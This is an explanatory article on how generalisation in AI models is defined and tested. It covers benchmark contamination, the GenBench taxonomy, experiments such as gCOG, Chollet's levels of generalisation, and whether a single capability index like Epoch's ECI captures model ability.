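# Measuring different kinds of generalisation in AI models, and what the results mean for capability assessment

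## What generalisation means and how it is tested

Generalisation, in machine learning, means success on problems that differ from those in a model's training data. For example, a spam filter has generalised if it blocks new spam, not just the messages it memorised in training. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and found little agreement on what good generalisation looks like or how to test for it.

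Any test of generalisation involves two sets of data: the examples the model is trained on and the problems it is tested on. The training distribution is the source and mix that the training examples come from, such as three-digit sums or English film reviews. For decades the usual test was to shuffle one collection of examples, train on most of it and score the model on the rest. This is called in-distribution testing because the test problems, though new, come from the same source in the same proportions. Out-of-distribution testing uses problems that differ from the training data in a stated way, and this difference is called the distribution shift.

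In most out-of-distribution tests, the distribution of questions, p(x), changes, while the rule that links a question x to its answer y, p(y|x), stays the same. When the rule changes as well, the right answer becomes unclear. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but may be praise in a mascara review. A model trained only on software reviews could hardly be expected to recognise the second meaning.

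The generalisation gap is the simplest summary of the result:

generalisation gap = in-distribution accuracy − out-of-distribution accuracy

Suppose a model is trained on three-digit additions. It gets 94% of 200 new three-digit sums right and 62% of 200 five-digit sums, a gap of 32 percentage points. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists this gap among the standard metrics.

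A smaller gap does not necessarily mean a better model. A second model that scores 60% on three-digit sums and 58% on five-digit sums has a gap of only 2 points, but it is worse than the first model at both. Part of the first model's 32-point gap is also unrelated to generalisation, because a five-digit sum has more columns to get wrong. A model that gets each column right 98% of the time, independently, would score about 94% on three digits and 90% on five. Such errors would account for roughly 4 of the 32 points, leaving 28 to explain.

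### Where a skill can come from

A language model can pick up a skill at several points. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model processes text from across the internet and adjusts its internal weights to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on chosen examples, such as questions with good replies. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts problems, a program checks each result, for instance by running the code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A user can also put worked examples in the prompt, which the model follows for that one conversation without any change to its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training, the training done after pretraining, and from extra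 computation at the time of use.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how much data was used to train a family of models whose training data are entirely public. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and a third used another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning followed. Each stage has its own distribution, so "out-of-distribution" is only meaningful relative to a stage. For example, a puzzle that is absent from the reinforcement-learning problems can be common in the web text used for pretraining.

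Pretraining has a yardstick of its own, the pretraining loss: the model's average error in predicting the next token, before any later training. Over N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | text before it)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss would be ln 4, about 1.39. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better on both scales.

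### One toy task and several kinds of novelty

One example is a small command language with two verbs and two modifiers. "Hop" produces the letter H and "step" produces S. "Twice" repeats whatever comes before it two times, and "thrice" three times. Modifiers stack, so "hop twice thrice" gives HHHHHH. The model outputs the string and its length.

The training data consist of seven commands, repeated many times: "hop", "step", "hop twice", "hop thrice", "step twice", "hop twice thrice" and "step twice twice". "Step" and "thrice" never occur together, and no command has more than two modifiers.

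| What is new | Test problem | Right answer | Name for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "do a hop two times" | HH, 2 | robustness |
| Pairing of known parts | "step thrice" | SSS, 3 | systematic generalisation |
| Length | "hop twice thrice twice" | HHHHHHHHHHHH, 12 | length generalisation |
| Method | "hop" followed by forty "twice"s, length only | 1,099,511,627,776 | transformative generalisation |
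| Domain | bars played in an eight-bar tune with a repeat sign | 16 | cross-domain transfer |
| The whole task | three examples of a code that spells words backwards, then "lamp" | pmal | no settled name |

Robustness means giving the same correct answer when the wording, format or setting changes but the problem does not. Compositional generalisation means solving new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. "Step thrice" tests its systematic form, in which known parts appear in a new pairing at familiar length and depth. Length generalisation means solving problems longer or more deeply nested than any in training. It overlaps with exploratory generalisation, which means applying a known method to more complex instances of the same kind of problem. But complexity can also grow in other ways, through larger numbers or more interacting rules.

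The command with forty "twice"s tests transformative generalisation, in which the problem requires a model to replace its familiar method with one that was not part of its training. In training, the model wrote out the letters and counted them. Forty doublings make more than a trillion letters, so it has to multiply instead of writing them out.

Cross-domain transfer is improvement in one field that results from training in another, so no single score can show it. For example, to test whether training on commands improves a model's answers about music, a tester has to ask it the same music question before and after that training and compare the answers.

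Novelty also comes in degrees. Transfer distance is how little a test problem shares with its paired training example. "Step thrice" shares a lot with "hop thrice", while the tune shares almost nothing with it. For this reason, the blogger shash42 argues in *Does "generalization" generalize?* that people should treat generalisation as a continuous spectrum, and attributes many disagreements about it to the word changing meaning with context.

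What a failure means depends on what the experimenter leaves out of the training data. Training on the seven commands and testing on "step thrice" is a controlled split, meaning that the test is new in exactly one way. If "thrice" had been missing from the training data, a wrong answer might mean only that the model never learned the word. If the test had been "step thrice twice twice", nobody could tell whether the new pairing of "step" with "thrice" or the length of the command had caused an error.

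### What outsiders cannot know about frontier models

Nobody outside the company can inspect the training data of a frontier model, one of the most capable commercial systems, the way anyone can read the seven commands. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose results it reports.

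New laws have done little to change this. The EU now requires public summaries of training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for them. The template asks providers to name the specific websites they crawl, but according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had done so. California also has a disclosure law, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general.

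Even if developers fully disclosed their training data, its size would still be a problem. Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data, and the close copies are hard to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's open post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They looked for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. An AI model judged the candidate matches, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Every problem in a set of short programming exercises had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in a set from programming competitions. Developers filter test items out of their data, mostly by looking for matching strings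 of characters, but no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

Exact copies also get through. The reinforcement-learning data for one Olmo 3 model contained at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test that the Olmo team reported scores on (the team has since fixed this). Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume their test problems are new to the model. Testers often have to make this assumption when the model is closed.

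### Three ways round the problem

Researchers can test generalisation most cleanly by training a model themselves on a controlled split. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), researchers trained a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, then tested it on stories with a chosen share of misspelled words. They knew everything in the training data and expected it to contain no spelling mistakes, so they could be nearly certain that typos were new to the model.

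Controlled experiments are expensive to run on large models. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that developing their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at rental rates, and an experiment that compares two training sets needs two runs. Most controlled experiments therefore use small models, and a failure in a small model may not recur in a large one.

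A cheaper compromise is to control only the last stage of training. Brand (2026), in *Let’s teach an LLM to play a game*, used reinforcement learning to teach Phi-1.5, a small existing model, the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Nobody knows what the model had learned about the puzzle in pretraining. Brand counts it as extrapolation if a model is bad at task A and improves after training on task B alone. After training on three- and four-disk puzzles, the model could solve two-disk puzzles and some five-disk puzzles. It could not solve six- or seven-disk puzzles, even in a longer run that included six-disk puzzles in training. This is a hobby experiment on one tiny model by someone who says he is not an AI researcher, so the design is more useful than the result.

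A tester who cannot retrain the model can write new problems after its training ends, or alter old ones. The model cannot have trained on exact copies of the new problems, but it may have trained on similar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues split a test of multi-step reasoning in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or rewordings of the 125 questions in one half, and scored it on both. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on the half used for training, and by about as much on the other half. A new question in a familiar format may be no more novel to a model than the questions in that other half were to Olmo 3.

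A leaked answer can still inflate a model's score after the question has been rewritten. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and made the right answer depend on a private fact that could not be deduced. Singh then trained two versions of each model so that, for every task, only one had seen the fact. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The advantage was 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh paraphrased the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh restructured them. An altered problem may also be harder than the original, so a lower score on it does not prove that the model memorised the original.

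The remaining option is material that is rare in any corpus, such as an obscure language or invented words. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a creature, told them it was a wug, and asked for the plural. Children who answered "wugs" must have applied a rule, because they had never heard the word. A language model, however, may well have been trained on a linguistics textbook that mentions wugs, and Hupkes and colleagues point out that it is difficult to establish that a word is new to a model without access to its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that models do worse in languages with little text online, so a wrong answer in such a language may come from poor reading and not measure the skill under test.

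### What a high score leaves open

Suppose a developer reports that its model gets 100% on a public test of fifty toy commands. The model could have got the same score by learning the rules, by training on thousands of commands that the developer generated in the style of the test, or by recalling the fifty commands and their answers from its training data.

Recall is the easiest of these to expose. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a trial with four base models (models straight out of pretraining). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with the next questions of the same test, in order and with their correct answers, and reproduced a typo from the original. When the researchers counted every recited question as wrong, ERNIE's average over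 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last of the four. Two of the other models lost less than 2 points. This adjustment is harsh because a model might be able to solve a question it can also recite, so 68.6 is not an estimate of ERNIE's actual ability.

Targeted training is harder to judge because it does produce ability, as Olmo 3's 20-point gain on unseen questions shows. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that such gains mostly did not carry over to related tests, a pattern they call shallow generalisation. Their evidence for the reasoning test is weak, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related test, where guessing gives about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show a modest gain. Developers can also train this way without leaked questions. Shash42 argues that they now need only a description of the kind of problem a test contains and money for tailored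 data.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to learn from the score. It doesn't matter to a customer who needs only those fifty kinds of command if the developer trained for them. Someone who takes the 100% as a sign that the model could also handle "step thrice", or forty "twice"s in a row, would need to test those commands and have some reason to think the developer had not already trained on them.

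## The case for measuring kinds of generalisation separately

Suppose a tester writes three sets of toy commands: 100 reworded, 100 with new pairings and 100 longer than any in training. Model A gets 90% on the first two sets and 0% on the long commands. Model B gets 60% on each set. Both average 60%, but a customer with long commands should choose B and a customer with only short ones should choose A. The average also depends on how many commands of each kind the tester includes. With twice as many long commands, A's average falls to 45% and B's stays at 60%.

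People who want separate measurements argue that "generalisation" refers to several abilities, and that a model can have one without another. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a similar point about difficulty. They plot a model's expected success against task difficulty. Two models can have the same average but very different curves if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so the average cannot predict how either would do on a harder mix of tasks.

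This argument holds only if the abilities vary separately in real models. If they always rose and fell together, measuring any one of them would be enough.

### The GenBench taxonomy

Hupkes and colleagues designed the GenBench taxonomy, which describes every generalisation experiment on five axes. *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2023) is a good example because it classifies its own study on all five. Moisio and colleagues took 300,000 English sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, with translations into German, French, Greek and Finnish. They divided the sentences so that the training and test sets used the same words at similar rates but combined them differently. For example, a model might train on sentences containing "workable" and others containing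 "solution", while "workable solution" appears only in the test set.

**Motivation** is the reason for running the test. Practical studies examine where a model can be used. Cognitive studies compare models with people, or use models to learn about people. Intrinsic studies test whether a model learned the task the way its developers intended, and fairness studies test whether it works for different groups of people. Moisio and colleagues give an intrinsic motivation first and a practical one second.

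**Type of generalisation** has six values. The translation study tests compositional generalisation. Structural generalisation means handling new grammatical forms, whether or not the model gets their meaning right. Three more types cover new tasks, new languages and new domains. The sixth is robustness, which here means that a model's solution does not depend on accidental patterns in its training data. For example, some models that judged whether one sentence contradicts another could often get the answer from the second sentence alone, because words like "not" were more common in the contradictions.

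**Type of shift** records whether the questions change between the two sets of data (a covariate shift), the rule for answering them changes (a label shift) or both change (a full shift). The taxonomy also has labels for studies with several shifts and for studies that assume a shift without verifying it. The translation study has a covariate shift, since the right translation of a sentence would be the same in either set.

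**Source of the shift** is where the difference between the two sets of data comes from. Researchers can use two collections that already differ, such as news articles and social media posts. They can split one natural collection artificially, as Moisio and colleagues did. They can also generate one or both sets, which gives them more control but makes the test data less like ordinary language.

**Locus of the shift** describes which stages of training and testing the difference lies between. Moisio and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so their shift is between training and test data. In other studies it is between fine-tuning data and the test, between pretraining and later training, between pretraining and the test, or in several of these places. The locus limits which models a method can handle. Moisio and colleagues note that their method does not directly suit a pretrained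 model whose pretraining data cannot be modified.

The six types are coarse. Systematic and length generalisation both count as compositional, and no type corresponds to transformative generalisation, which the mathematics benchmark OMEGA tests separately.

### What researchers test and what they neglect

Hupkes and colleagues used the taxonomy to classify experiments in their own field. The published version of their review covers over 700 experiments, according to the project's website, GenBench, and 543 papers, according to *GenBench*, a summary by the training site DAIR.AI. The detailed figures here come from the earlier version, which covers 619 experiments in 449 papers.

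More than 30% of those experiments tested generalisation across domains, the most common type. Robustness, new tasks and compositional generalisation came next. Structural generalisation and generalisation across languages were the least common. Only 3% of the studies were motivated by fairness.

The vast majority of studies looked at covariate shifts. Most placed the shift between the training (or fine-tuning) data and the test data, and few looked at pretraining. Most of the assumed shifts were in direct tests of pretrained models, and their share of all studies grew over the five years before the review. The literature is therefore weakest on direct testing, which matters most for current systems because it is the usual way to assess a commercial language model.

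The review also found mismatches between aims and methods. Practical reasons were the most common motivation, but more than 20% of the studies with that motivation used artificially divided or fully generated data. It is unclear how much a company can learn from such a study about a model's performance on real documents. Researchers mostly tested compositional generalisation on fully generated data. Hupkes and colleagues knew of very few studies that compared results across different sources of shift.

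These counts don't cover all research on generalisation. The reviewers searched one archive of language-processing papers for titles and abstracts containing "generalise" or "generalisation", so they may have missed work that uses other words, such as "transfer". They also left out studies that combine text with images or other kinds of data.

### Three kinds of novelty in the same models

To find out whether models can do well on one kind of generalisation and badly on another, researchers have to test the same models on several kinds. Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024) did this at IBM in *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning*. Their benchmark, gCOG, pairs an instruction with a ten-by-ten grid of coloured letters. The model might have to say whether an orange "t" exists, or where the blue "z" is. Eight such operations, 26 letters and 10 colours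 make 2,080 simple instructions. Instructions can also be joined by conditions, as in "if a pink 't' exists, give the location of the blue 'z'; otherwise, give the shape of the green object". The researchers call a simple instruction depth 1 and an instruction with one condition depth 3, and further conditions raise the depth to 5 and 7.

The researchers trained six kinds of small neural network from scratch. Two used cross-attention, which lets the instruction determine how much weight each part of the grid gets. Every model learned its training data well, with over 92% accuracy on the simple instructions and over 98% on the conditional ones used to test new combinations. The table shows how the models performed on problems outside that data.

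| What was new | Training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| More distractors (irrelevant objects in the grid) | 1 to 5 distractors | 10 to 40 distractors | Both cross-attention models did very well; most others got worse as distractors increased |
| New pairings | Each object with some of the operations | The same objects with other operations | All models above 78%, both cross-attention models above 97%; chance is about 33% |
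| New combinations with one condition | Depths 1 and 3 | Unseen combinations at depth 3 | Best model 65.7%, next best 54.1% |
| Greater complexity | Depths 1 and 3 | Depths 5 and 7 | Every model at or below chance |

The new combinations caused only part of the difficulty at depth 3. The best model scored only 75.4% on fresh depth-3 problems of the kind it had trained on, and its generalisation gap, the further drop on new combinations, was about 10 points.

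The researchers then varied the size of a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, from one layer to four. Extra layers improved performance on distractors, new pairings and new combinations, but made no difference at depths 5 and 7. Changing how the models encoded the order of the instruction did not help at those depths either, although it had helped on other tasks in earlier studies. Ito and colleagues suggest that this is because a new pairing only requires a model to swap elements within a structure it already knows, whereas a deeper instruction has a new structure.

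This is good evidence that a high score on new pairings does not guarantee any success on more complex problems. It also shows a weakness in GenBench's categories. Both tests count as compositional, so an average over that type would combine scores above 97% with scores no better than guessing.

The experiment provides much less evidence about current commercial models. The largest network had four layers, and all six designs had to pick an answer from 138 options without writing out intermediate steps. Ito and colleagues describe the failure at greater depth as a fundamental limitation of existing designs, which is a strong conclusion to draw from networks this small.

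### Chollet's levels

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, arranged generalisation in levels instead of kinds. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete list of positions. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the developers did not foresee. One of Chollet's examples is a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that have only abstract similarities to anything the system has dealt with before.

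Chollet also distinguished what is new to the system from what is new to its developers. If the developers knew about a task and wrote rules for it, some of the credit for the system's success belongs to them, even if the system never trained on that task.

This leads to his main objection to ordinary tests. Developers can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to do anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it had. In outline, each task contributes

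skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to the total. Priors are the relevant knowledge built into the system before it starts learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution cannot be worked out from the training examples. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, both with priors of 1 in some made-up unit. If one needed 2 units of experience and the other needed 5, the first contributes twice as much (1/3 against 1/6).

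Nobody can calculate Chollet's formal measure for a real model, because it uses the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general procedure can find that length. His practical substitute was ARC, the original ARC-AGI test, a set of coloured-grid puzzles with only a few examples each. He designed it to rely on basic knowledge that people share, such as counting and the idea of an object.

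Dhar and colleagues object that "intelligence" has no stable definition and that tests like ARC are poor guides to usefulness. They compare ARC scores with LMArena, where people vote for the chatbot answer they prefer, and find that a model with a higher ARC score does not necessarily do better in LMArena. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score. It is a weaker argument against Chollet's definition, because that definition deliberately discounts experience, and a chatbot's popularity may depend heavily on experience.

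But Chollet's levels cannot replace measuring each kind of generalisation separately. All of the gCOG tests would rank low on his scale because they use the same eight operations on the same sort of grid, yet the results range from nearly perfect to no better than guessing.

### Separate kinds or one continuous scale

shash42, who treats generalisation as a continuous spectrum, rejects discrete kinds altogether. On this view, success depends on how far a problem is from the training data and on how much training the model had on similar problems. The number of distributions that somebody could describe also explodes combinatorially, so any list of kinds will be incomplete. Instead of adding to the list, shash42 wants new ways to measure how efficiently models adapt to unfamiliar situations by learning from interaction. This is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency.

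Hupkes and colleagues concede some of this. They list as a limitation of their taxonomy that its axes do not record how large a shift is, which may matter a great deal for difficulty. GenBench's guidance for classifying papers also accepts that there is probably always some covariate shift between pretraining and fine-tuning. It advises against marking every such case, because a label that applied to everything would not be useful.

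But generalisation can be continuous without having only one dimension. Moisio and colleagues measured two distances between their training and test sets, one for words (with the grammatical relations between them) and one for combinations of words. Both use the formula

divergence = 1 − Σ pᵏ × q¹⁻ᵏ

where p is an item's share of the training set, q is its share of the test set, and k is a constant. They set k to 0.5 for words. For combinations they set it to 0.1, which makes it matter more whether a combination occurs in training at all than how often. The result is 0 if the two sets match exactly and 1 if they have nothing in common. For example, if a model trains on "hop twice" and "step thrice" and the test is "hop thrice" and "step twice", the divergence is 0 for words and 1 for pairings.

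The researchers compared a random division of the parliamentary sentences with one designed to make the combinations in the two parts as different as possible. The random division had a divergence of 0.13 for words and 0.52 for combinations. The designed division had a divergence of 0.002 or less for words and 1.0 for combinations. Models did slightly but consistently worse on the designed division in all four languages.

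A third division had word divergence almost as low as the designed one, but a combination divergence of only 0.10. The fall in score from this division to the designed one is therefore a better estimate of the effect of new combinations. On a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, the score fell from 54.2 to 50.1 for German and from 50.5 to 48.3 for Finnish, and the falls for French and Greek were between these two. These falls may understate the effect, because the divergence calculation left out the most common and the rarest words, so many combinations in the test were not new. Moisio and colleagues also say they have not conclusively shown that the test measures compositional ability.

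A defender of the single scale could reply that combinations count for more than words in the overall distance. The gCOG results do not rule this out. If depth 5 is very far from the training data, every model would score at chance there, and a small improvement from extra layers would not show.

Changes in the models' ranking are harder to explain if all novelty lies on one scale. If models differed only in how far along that scale they could go, a model that beat another on one test should not lose to it on a different test. In gCOG, one of the cross-attention models beat a simple recurrent network, an older design that processes its input in sequence, on new pairings. But the recurrent network did better than that model on new combinations at depth 3, where it came second with 54.1%. This is the only such reversal in gCOG and it is between small networks, so it is only weak evidence against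 a single scale.

Testers can design a test before the argument is settled. Ito and colleagues raised the number of distractors in steps from 10 to 40 and, separately, the depth of the instructions from 5 to 7, measuring distance within each kind. Two kinds need separate scores if models rank differently on them, or if some change to a model improves one and not the other. If neither ever happens, a tester can merge the scores without losing information.

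## The case for one general measure of capability

A model that beats another at mathematics usually beats it at coding too. If this is true of most abilities, the ranking of models rarely changes from one test to the next, and one overall score carries most of the information in a long list of separate scores.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects results from benchmarks (standard tests), compared benchmarks in pairs to see how similarly they rank models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks would agree on which of two random models is better about 80% of the time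 when they are in the same category and about 75% of the time when they are not, so changing the subject makes little difference.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of similar data. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum, called the first component, captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and the main ones ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so it is close to a plain average of the scores.

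Other datasets give higher figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark are enough to approximate a large table of public scores. It used this pattern to predict missing scores, which could save money now that some developers report more than 40 results for a single release.

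A general score can also predict a result that was not used to compute it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one score and compared it with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The combined score explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

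### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The combined score became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A single benchmark can't separate two models if it is so hard that both score 0%, or if it is too easy for both. Combining benchmarks helps because, if enough models have each been tested on several, the overlaps link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. Models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be placed on the same scale.

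The index gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

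For example, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI have a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.966, which the formula converts to an expected score of 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59% on it. A model has to gain about 13 points of ability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML.

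In practice Epoch knows only the scores, and has to estimate all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Suppose a model gets 72% on ARC-AGI but 45% on WeirdML. The first score suggests an ability of about 150 and the second about 143. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the best compromise is about 149, because ARC-AGI is steeper and so gives more precise information near its difficulty. An ability of 149 predicts 68% on ARC-AGI and 57% on WeirdML, which is 4 points too low and 12 points too high. One number is enough if these errors, called residuals, are small and random, but a pattern in them means that one number doesn't capture something real about the models' abilities.

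On this scale, the deeper instructions in the gCOG experiment are a much harder benchmark. A single ability can therefore explain why the networks score low on them, but it cannot explain a change in the networks' ranking beyond what noise would produce.

The original version of the index fitted its data fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predicted scores explained, on average, 81% of the variation in the actual scores. This figure somewhat overstates the fit, because the same scores were also used to estimate the abilities. Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and say they chose it mainly for simplicity.

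### "Claudiness" and two possible worlds

Epoch's second component, the largest pattern left after the first, has positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights on tests of vision and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch named it "Claudiness". It is only slightly larger than the components found in random data of the same shape, so it might be noise, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding and on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their residuals, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and several doing worse than predicted on one that uses images.

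Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could produce a large first component. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. They invest in all the abilities at once because customers want models that can do everything.

The following made-up scores show why it is hard to tell which world we are in.

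| Release | What the developer pays for | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Coding and maths | Coding 40%, maths 35% | Coding 40%, maths 35% |
| Second | Coding and maths | Coding 60%, maths 55% | Coding 60%, maths 55% |
| Third | Coding only | Coding 80%, maths 75% | Coding 80%, maths 55% |

Until the third release, the two worlds produce identical scores, with a perfect correlation between coding and maths. The scores differ only when a developer neglects a field. Epoch treats Claudiness as a mild case of this, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch considers this only a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though it might also improve their models in other fields.

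Psychologists have had a similar argument about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed general intelligence to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates this statistical pattern from the claim that a single capacity causes it. One rival explanation, from 1916, is that each test draws on many small abilities, some of which it shares with other tests. The scores would then correlate even without a general ability.

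The difference matters most for tasks that nobody has trained a model to do. In the deep world, a high ECI is a reason to expect a model to do these tasks well, whereas in the contingent world it mainly reflects what developers have invested in so far.

### Models from different years

Correlations between tests can also be high because the data cover many years of progress. Suppose three models from 2023 score 10%, 12% and 14% on a coding test and 14%, 12% and 10%, respectively, on a maths test. Three models from 2026 score 80%, 82% and 84% on coding and 84%, 82% and 80% on maths. Within each year, models that score higher on coding score lower on maths, so the rank correlation is −1. Across all six models it is +0.54, because every 2026 model beats every 2023 model on both tests.

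Epoch warns of this problem in its own correlations. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. The same problem affects Ho and colleagues' 85% figure.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a University of Oxford study, examines how much of the general factor is progress over time. Its main analysis covered the 96 model configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks in a public leaderboard. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. Removing the trend in release dates from each benchmark lowered this by 14.9 points, to about 60%. Zhu points out that the trend includes real progress. If newer models are better at everything because they have more general ability, removing the trend removes some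 of that ability too.

In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. One factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and Kearns considers it a proxy for model size. After Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so among models of similar size, those that do well on one task still tend to do well on others.

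Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory, because it splits into two large factors and a smaller one when the statistical model includes size. But Kearns also replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-curve. With the S-curve and no term for size, the two largest factors explained 41% and 37% of the shared variance. Adding size gave 41% and 36%. The split therefore seems to come from the curve, and is little evidence about the effect of size.

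Krakauer instead analysed each period separately, using four older benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The drop might mean that models have become more specialised, but the later group contained only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

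Comparing only models from a single period also biases the correlations downward. These models are closer in ability, so noise affects their order more, and the correlations fall even if a general ability exists. Dates therefore explain part of the general factor, but the evidence from Zhu and Kearns suggests that a substantial part would remain after accounting for dates.

### Benchmarks made for current models

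AI benchmarks and AI models develop together, a problem that designers of human intelligence tests do not usually face. Krakauer notes that benchmark designers know what current models can do, and that developers then optimise their models for the benchmarks. A test that all models pass or all models fail soon drops out of use. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are widely used and not yet saturated, meaning that top models still have room to improve. Developers also have the most reason to train for these benchmarks.

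If every developer trains for the same benchmarks, the scores will rise together in the contingent world as well. Epoch accepts that the index may overestimate models whose developers have trained for the benchmarks. The index can still rank models on the kinds of work that the benchmarks cover, but it is less reliable as evidence about other work. Highly specialised models can also get a low ECI despite being excellent in their own field.

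Epoch suggests testing this with an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual. Scores that followed the general component would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders cannot tell what is unusual for a model without seeing its training data.

### Adding people to the scale

Including people as well as models shows how much the index depends on who takes the tests. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the opposite, and no single ability can explain both patterns.

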